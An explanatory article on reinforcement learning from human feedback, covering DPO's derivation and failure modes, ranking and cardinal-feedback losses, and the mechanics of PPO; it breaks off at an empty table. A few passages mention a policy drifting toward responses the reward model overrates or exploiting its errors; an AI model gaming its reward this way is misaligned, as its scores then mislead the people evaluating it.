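# The trade-off between alignment performance and computational cost in reinforcement learning from human feedback

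## What are ranking-based and trajectory-based feedback methods, and what is being traded?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of techniques for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A pretrained model can write fluently but still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers, and RLHF uses people's judgements of its answers to correct this.

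Training can use those judgements in several ways, which require very different amounts of computation. Some methods learn directly from comparisons between finished responses. Others have the model generate new responses during training and then score them, or parts of them, which takes more computation. Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation produces a model that people like better.

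### The standard pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline based on that of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct text to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so after this stage developers ask them only for comparisons.

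In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and training keeps little beyond that choice. Some early projects asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still reduced each rating to a simple choice before training on it.

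The comparisons go into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

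Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

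In the last stage the language model goes by its reinforcement learning name, the policy, with the symbol $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

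where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The expression is the average reward of the policy's own responses minus a charge, the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

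The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, which raises the score without improving the answers. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, adds that the penalty also keeps the policy from concentrating its probability on a few high-scoring responses. Developers commonly optimize the objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, though Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works on pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model. The pipeline can also run more than once, and Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

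### One response, two descriptions

The reward model scores finished responses, but the policy writes them one token at a time, so *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the problem at two levels. At the completion level, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action, a setup that reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit. At the token level, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, each next token is an action, and the response is a trajectory, or sequence of decisions. The response in the South African example is one decision at the completion level but dozens at the token level, including the choice of "Cyril" over "Jacob".

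As long as the only reward is a score for the finished response, the choice of description matters less than one might think. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to train language models with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more probable. The update multiplies every token's term by the same number, the reward of the whole response minus a baseline, so the tokens in "Cyril" and in the closing advice to check a recent source get equal credit.

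Cai reaches the same conclusion from the token-level description. When a policy generates text, each new state is the previous state plus the token just chosen, and nothing else in the environment affects it. If the reward scores the response as a whole, the token-level gradient reduces to the whole-response gradient. *Back to Basics* (2024) goes further and argues that RLHF doesn't need to model partial responses. That argument depends on there being a single final score, so it no longer applies when parts of the response are scored.

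The parts may be larger than tokens. The natural unit is a step in a mathematical solution and a turn in a conversation. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that a user's satisfaction often emerges only after several exchanges, which is a reason to judge the conversation as a whole. According to Lambert, however, annotators normally judge only the reply to the last prompt.

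*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in how much behaviour annotators judge at once. Judging a long stretch gives them context and covers a lot of behaviour with one judgement, but it doesn't show which part led to that judgement (the credit assignment problem). Feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from, but it is often impractical or tedious for people to give.

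### The two labels are loose

Feedback can be both ranking-based and trajectory-based, since people can rank trajectories. Comparisons and rankings of trajectories were ordinary forms of feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 and from which RLHF grew. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this development through the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, which many authors cite as the start of RLHF. In that work, people also compared pieces of an agent's behaviour. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives the formula for such comparisons, which is Bradley-Terry with fragments of trajectories in place of responses.

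*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a later method from robotics and simulated control designed to get more than one training pair from each human answer. It keeps the best trajectory so far and asks a person to compare it with a new one. If B has beaten A and C then beats B, the algorithm adds "C beats A" to the data without asking anyone. If C loses to B, the algorithm cannot infer how C compares with A. Over long random sequences, the method yields close to two pairs per answer on average, while a variant that always compares the newest trajectory with the one just before it yields about 1.39.

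Hwang and colleagues report an average reward 29.0% higher than with ordinary pairwise comparison on locomotion tasks, and a success rate 25.0% higher on manipulation tasks. The saving depends on preferences being transitive, and the derived pairs are not independent, because one mistaken answer can make several of them wrong. These tasks do not involve language, but they are a literal case of people ranking trajectories.

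Writers on language models also use "trajectory" inconsistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes comparisons between two texts as preferences over a pair of trajectories, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) equates a trajectory with the prompt plus the full generated text. Kaufmann and colleagues call the whole-response view "trajectory-wise" and contrast it with a "token-wise" view, which is nearly the opposite of what "trajectory-based" suggests. In a footnote, Cai declines to call full completions trajectories because readers may confuse the term with the reinforcement learning concept.

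The surveys that sort these methods draw their lines elsewhere. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, classify by the source and format of the feedback and by how developers model and use it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, separate feedback, reward design and optimisation. The definitions that follow are therefore working definitions and not an established taxonomy:

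- A **ranking-based method** trains the policy with a loss on comparisons or orderings of whole responses.
- A **trajectory-based method** samples trajectories from the policy and assigns reward to them or to their parts.

Ranking-based and trajectory-based methods differ in how the policy learns. A PPO pipeline also uses human comparisons, but it is trajectory-based because they reach the policy as scores on responses it has just generated. *RRHF* (2023) is ranking-based because it orders several candidate responses by the probability the policy gives each, then trains the policy until that order agrees with human preference. *RRC* (2026) is less clear-cut because it uses rankings, but it is trajectory-based because it uses them to construct rewards for reinforcement learning.

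### Three choices that the labels bundle together

A typical ranking-based method trains on judgments of whole responses in a fixed dataset, using a loss like those in supervised learning. A typical trajectory-based method trains on freshly generated responses using a reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes scores individual steps. Developers can change how detailed the feedback is, whether responses are freshly generated, or which optimiser they use, without changing the other two.

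The choice of optimiser does not determine granularity, which is the amount of text that each piece of feedback covers. PPO treats every token as an action, but in ordinary RLHF it receives the reward model's score only at the last token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between token-level optimisation and sequence-level supervision. It argues that this affects the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected. With one final reward and poor estimates of the expected reward along the way, most tokens in a response get an advantage of the same sign, so training pushes good and bad tokens in the same direction.

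Freshness refers to where the responses come from. Training is offline when they come from a fixed dataset, online when the policy generates new ones at every update, and semi-online when developers refresh them periodically. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that this distinction depends on the data, not the algorithm. DPO, which most people know as an offline method, can run online if an evaluator can rank new pairs as the policy produces them. By their strict standard, responses from the starting policy are stale after the first update. Lambert notes a looser usage, in which data is "on-policy" if it comes from the current family of models.

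Some sources use "online" to describe the labels instead. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), online RLHF means that developers keep collecting preference data during the process. An ordinary PPO run generates new responses but is not online in this sense, because a reward model trained on earlier human judgements scores those responses in place of annotators.

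The optimiser is the rule that turns feedback into changes in the policy's weights. Ranking-based and trajectory-based methods use similar rules. Cai shows that the DPO update has the form of REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues likewise write reinforcement learning and supervised methods as one gradient formula with different coefficients.

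Experiments that compare PPO with DPO trained on a fixed dataset change both the optimiser and the freshness of the samples. If PPO performs better, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. Giving DPO fresh samples might have closed the gap with less compute than PPO.

### What is being traded

The costs include computation, memory and elapsed time. Computation is the arithmetic needed to generate responses, score them and update the models. Memory depends largely on how many models the hardware must hold at once; *RRHF* claims to need only one or two during tuning. Elapsed time doesn't depend only on the amount of computation, because a policy generates each response token by token, and processors may sit idle while the longest response finishes.

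Human labels are another cost. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000 and delivered over roughly six weeks, and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that feedback from AI models can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation, so developers can spend less on annotators by using more computation. A method that saves one resource may still use a lot of another. SeqRank, for example, needs fewer human answers but does not reduce the computation for each policy update.

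Alignment performance is harder to define, and researchers mostly use one of three measures. The most common for open-ended prompts is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Win rates can mislead because judges may favour longer responses. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, and a judge with this bias will credit a method for making answers longer.

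Researchers also report reward at a given KL divergence from the reference model. A policy can often gain reward just by moving further from that model, so two methods are comparable only at the same divergence. But the reward model is imperfect. Ji and colleagues warn that reward models often generalise badly from one domain to another, and a policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which would inflate its score.

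Accuracy can measure performance on mathematics, code and other tasks with known answers without preference judgments. However, it doesn't measure preference. Lambert points out that annotators choose the best of the responses they are shown, which need not be correct. A correct solution can also be one that nobody would want to read.

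## How do ranking-based methods learn from comparisons?

DPO is the best-known ranking-based method, and many later ones modify its loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the standard pipeline's objective, which is average reward minus a KL penalty. It shows that developers can aim for the same solution without training a reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

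### Deriving the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose for the moment that we know the reward $r$. The policy should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

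The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the objective simplifies to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no effect on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

If response A's reward is one point higher than response B's, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

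The formula is no use for computing the policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, which allows more than $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

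$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

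The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

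This is the usual reward-model loss, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model as an implicit reward. The objective no longer has an explicit KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the use of the reference model imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

Writing the reward this way loses no generality. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a shift can put any reward function into the implicit form.

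In the DPO recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have the model that generated its responses, so Rafailov and colleagues advise them to train a substitute reference model on the preferred responses first. DPO generates no text during training, which accounts for much of its saving in computation. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

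### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio to the reference model is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy gives the chosen response 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected one 0.37 times. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55.

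The gradient shows what training does with this pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

An update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.43. Including the factor $\beta$, the full coefficient is 0.043. The weight is larger for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, as these cases show:

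| State of the pair | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Wrong order | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Both less probable | −5 | −8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight fades slowly when $\beta$ is small, so DPO keeps widening the gap between two responses long after the policy ranks them correctly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the two log-ratios are 22 apart, which means the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of more than three billion.

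Every token of a response receives the same coefficient, here 0.043, as in REINFORCE with a single final reward. Token probabilities can still change by different amounts, because a token whose probability is already close to 1 has almost no gradient. If both responses open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly. After the responses diverge, the loss doesn't mark any token as more important than another, although later researchers have interpreted DPO's log-ratios as token-level rewards.

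### Lists of responses

Annotators can rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine per prompt. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that OpenAI's researchers then converted each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses.

The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It assumes that a person picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

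$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being picked from the three, and the second then has a 73% chance of being picked over the third. The full order therefore has a probability of 49%. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's substitution also works here, because $Z(x)$ contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator of every fraction and cancels.

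Two early ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF (both 2023), use the policy's own probabilities, without a ratio to a reference model. RRHF compares responses by their average log-probability per token and stops adjusting them once the order is right. SLiC-HF compares pairs and continues until the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization, 2023) replaces the reward in the Plackett-Luce formula with the average log-probability per token. The main variant of LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization, 2024) combines DPO's log-ratios with a weighting from search engine research that penalizes mistakes near the top of the list more heavily.

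Ranking a longer list can provide more information. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ responses, so a ranking provides at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits: 1 bit for two responses, 4.6 for four and 18.5 for nine. A ranking reaches this limit only if every order was equally likely beforehand. If we can already predict the choice between two responses with 90% confidence, learning the answer provides 0.47 bits on average.

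Annotators read less when they rank nine responses than when they judge separate pairs. Eighteen separate pairs also provide up to 18 bits of information, but someone has to read 36 responses to judge them. Sorting the nine still takes effort, since guaranteeing the full order by pairwise comparison requires at least 19 comparisons. Naming only the best two of five, in order, is easier and provides up to 4.3 of the 6.9 bits in a full ranking of five.

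Tang and Feng tested this kind of partial ranking. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), turns a statistical model of how people choose from a set into a training loss. They tried two such models. The first, the multinomial logit, extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets and gives Plackett-Luce for rankings. The second, Mallows-RMJ, assumes one true order and that people are less likely to make a choice the further it departs from that order. Under this model, the better of two responses wins with a fixed probability, however far ahead it is.

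The two models lead to different updates. In DPO, the weight on a pair approaches 1 as the policy's implicit rewards favour the rejected response more strongly. The Mallows loss gives most weight to pairs with similar implicit rewards and very little to pairs where the rejected response is strongly favoured, so labelling errors in those pairs do less damage. Tang and Feng suggest that this robustness may explain the Mallows model's good results.

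In the experiments, language models generated several responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them rather than people. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judged by GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer responses.

| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
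| DPO | One pair | 40.24 | 41.24 | 32.6 |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.47 | 33.02 | 29.6 |
| Multinomial logit | Single best | 48.08 | 41.33 | 35.6 |
| Multinomial logit | Top two | 47.69 | 40.12 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 48.71 | 39.33 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 53.01 | 41.95 | 37.2 |

The best method beats DPO by almost 13 points on the raw AlpacaEval score. Using the Mallows loss on ordinary pairs, without lists, produces about two thirds of that gain. The lead shrinks to 0.7 points after adjustment for length, so much of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers. On the other two models, the method's length-controlled score was 6 points higher than DPO's for Mistral-7B and 2 points lower for Gemma-2-9B.

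The clearest evidence for list losses is in the second row. Training DPO on all the pairs from a top-two ranking gave worse results than training it on a single pair, while the multinomial logit did better with the same ranking. With five responses, ranking the top three or four gave about the same results as ranking the top two, perhaps because the order of middling responses is harder to judge. Both RRHF and SLiC-HF scored well below DPO in the same experiments, but these two methods have identical AlpacaEval scores and standard errors, which suggests a mistake in at least one entry.

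All the losses based on Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce also assume that one set of scores can explain everyone's choices. Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample in which three people rank three responses as C > A > B, B > C > A, and A > B > C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, models the preferences directly and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, but this is a harder optimisation problem.

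### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking records which response is better but not by how much, so correcting a typing error and removing dangerous medical advice each count as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that any training algorithm that has only this ordinal data can arrive at the wrong model.

Suppose that developers can build only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 is better on the medical prompt and Model 2 is better on the style prompt. One developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about style, but they agree about which response is better on each prompt. Their comparisons are therefore identical, so any algorithm that learns from them selects the same model for both developers. That model is wrong for one of them, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

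The result matters only when training has to lower quality on some prompts to raise it on others. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of this in a DPO run, where the average loss fell but 27 of 100 validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that preferences of different strengths can produce nearly the same frequency, since almost everyone would choose the corrected spelling and the safe medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. A model can still generalise from similar pairs, but its estimate of strength then depends on assumptions about how the pairs are related.

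Their remedy is to ask for cardinal feedback, which measures the size of a preference. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. No money changed hands. The annotators reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A variant of DPO called CDPO then trains the margin to match the stated amount $w$, where $y'$ is the response that the annotator would pay to get in place of $y$:

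$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

DPO always rewards a wider margin, whereas this loss is lowest when the margin equals $w$.

Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO with DPO in three experiments. In the simplest, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could practically say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the next experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators, and CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO. That test suits CDPO, because it received the exact differences in reward while DPO received only their signs.

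The last experiment used the human payments to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% for CDPO and 52.8% for DPO. CDPO did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as one would expect if it concentrates on important cases. It also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard, but both rates were very low, at 5.9% for CDPO and 3.8% for DPO. CDPO's advantage was much smaller with real labels than in the simulation.

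*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) addresses the same gap without asking annotators for a number. It uses other records as signs of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly someone answered or how many annotators agreed. It sorts the comparisons by that signal, strongest first, within groups such as one annotator's answers, so that a naturally slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. It then trains a reward model so that stronger preferences correspond to larger differences in score. The training loss is again Plackett-Luce, but it ranks comparisons instead of responses.

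On a dataset with four annotators per comparison, using their agreement as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 points. It also matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times, which had worked well in simulations, did not help. Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

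The objection about spelling and medicine also applies to ResponseRank. All four annotators would probably agree in both cases, so agreement would give the two preferences the same strength. Measuring agreement also adds annotation work, since each pair needs several judgements. For language, Kaufmann and colleagues tested reward models but not the language models trained with them, so it is unclear how much the gain improves a policy's answers.

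A ranking also does not identify which part of a response the annotator preferred, which is the credit assignment problem. The annotator in the South African example may have chosen the second answer for the correct name, for the advice to check a recent source, or for both. Over many comparisons, a model can learn which feature matters if the two appear separately often enough. Stating the strength of the preference would not identify the reason for this pair, because a payment of five dollars also applies to the whole response.

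### Why the chosen response can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.55. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 give the same loss, even though the policy is now about 150 times less likely than the reference model to produce the preferred response.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain why training can make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. The loss approaches its minimum if the probability of the rejected response falls to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. The pressure to lower the rejected response's probability also grows as that probability falls, because the slope of the loss with respect to it contains its reciprocal. The two responses often share wording and content, so an update that suppresses one is likely to suppress the other.

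Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of a standard preference dataset for 100 epochs. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, but those of the rejected responses fell faster. Repeating so little data so many times exaggerates the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how large the fall would be in an ordinary run.

The lost probability has to go to other responses, including ones that nobody has judged. Zeng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research in which the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The data contain only one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 1% and the third 99% minimises the DPO loss, because the second has no probability left. The formula for $\pi^*$ rules this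 out, since a response with zero probability under the reference model must keep zero probability. DPO loses that guarantee when it replaces $\pi^*$ with a freely trained policy, because its loss compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset.

Several methods try to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. The most direct adds an ordinary supervised loss on that response, but with common settings this term affects the response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO loss does. In the Qwen experiment, it moved the policy far from the reference model. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its original value.

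Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture can't reach zero, so making the rejected response less likely eventually does little to reduce the loss. When training on a single pair with an equal mixture, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

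On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3 with the small Qwen model. With a 7-billion-parameter one, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. These differences could be chance, because the researchers ran each configuration only once and the test has only 541 prompts.

If both responses in a pair are poor, the optimal policy should make both less likely and favour something better, so a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault. In the IFEval tests, DPO still scored about two points higher than the supervised model it started from. But a fixed set of pairs contains no evidence about whether the responses that gain probability are better or worse. Zeng and colleagues advise against DPO when the data cover few of the possible answers, and mention running it online as one workaround.

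## How do trajectory-based methods learn from sampled responses and steps?

Trajectory-based methods sample responses from the policy throughout training and score each one, so a response that is becoming more common is soon sampled and scored. DPO, by contrast, can raise the probability of responses that nobody has judged. PPO is the standard trajectory-based method, and most alternatives change or remove one of its parts.

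### One iteration of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, PPO uses four models: the policy, a frozen reward model, a frozen reference model, and a critic that uses a partial response to predict the reward still to come. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides each iteration into generation, assessment and training.

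In the generation stage, the policy produces a response, called a rollout, to each prompt in a batch by sampling each token from its own probabilities. Later steps compare the updated policy with the version that produced the rollout, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the system needs the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ assigned to each token.

Assessment begins with the reward model's score for the finished response, which goes to the last token. Each token also carries its own share of the KL penalty, an arrangement that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes as the standard approach. For token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the reward is

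$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives it 0.3. That token costs 0.07. If the two probabilities were the other way round, the token would earn 0.07, but these bonuses never outweigh the charges on average. The charges for all the tokens add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response, and the average of that quantity over the policy's responses is the KL penalty in the original objective.

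The critic then makes one pass over the same response and estimates, before each token, how much reward is still to come. After every batch, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Besta and colleagues explain that the critic has to keep learning while the reward model stays fixed because the expected reward for a half-written answer depends on the policy that will finish it, and the policy changes at every iteration.

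The advantage of a token comes from comparing the critic's estimates before and after it. Writing $V_t$ for the estimate before token $t$, the one-step change is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

with $V_{T+1} = 0$, because nothing follows the last token. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and a value of 1 leaves them at full weight. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, adds the changes that follow a token, with weights that shrink at each step:

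$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much training relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the one-step change, so an error in the critic directly affects the update. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus $V_t$. This removes the bias from the critic's errors, but the result is noisy because it depends on the random sampling of every later token. More samples reduce noise but not bias, which can lead training to a poor policy however much data it has.

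In the training stage, PPO increases the probability of tokens with positive advantages and reduces it for tokens with negative ones. Generating responses is expensive, so developers want to make several updates from each batch, but after the first update the samples no longer come from the current policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of new to old probability for each token,

$$q_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

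and maximises the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(q_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(q_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a value Schulman and colleagues suggest, there are four cases outside the range:

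| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this token on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
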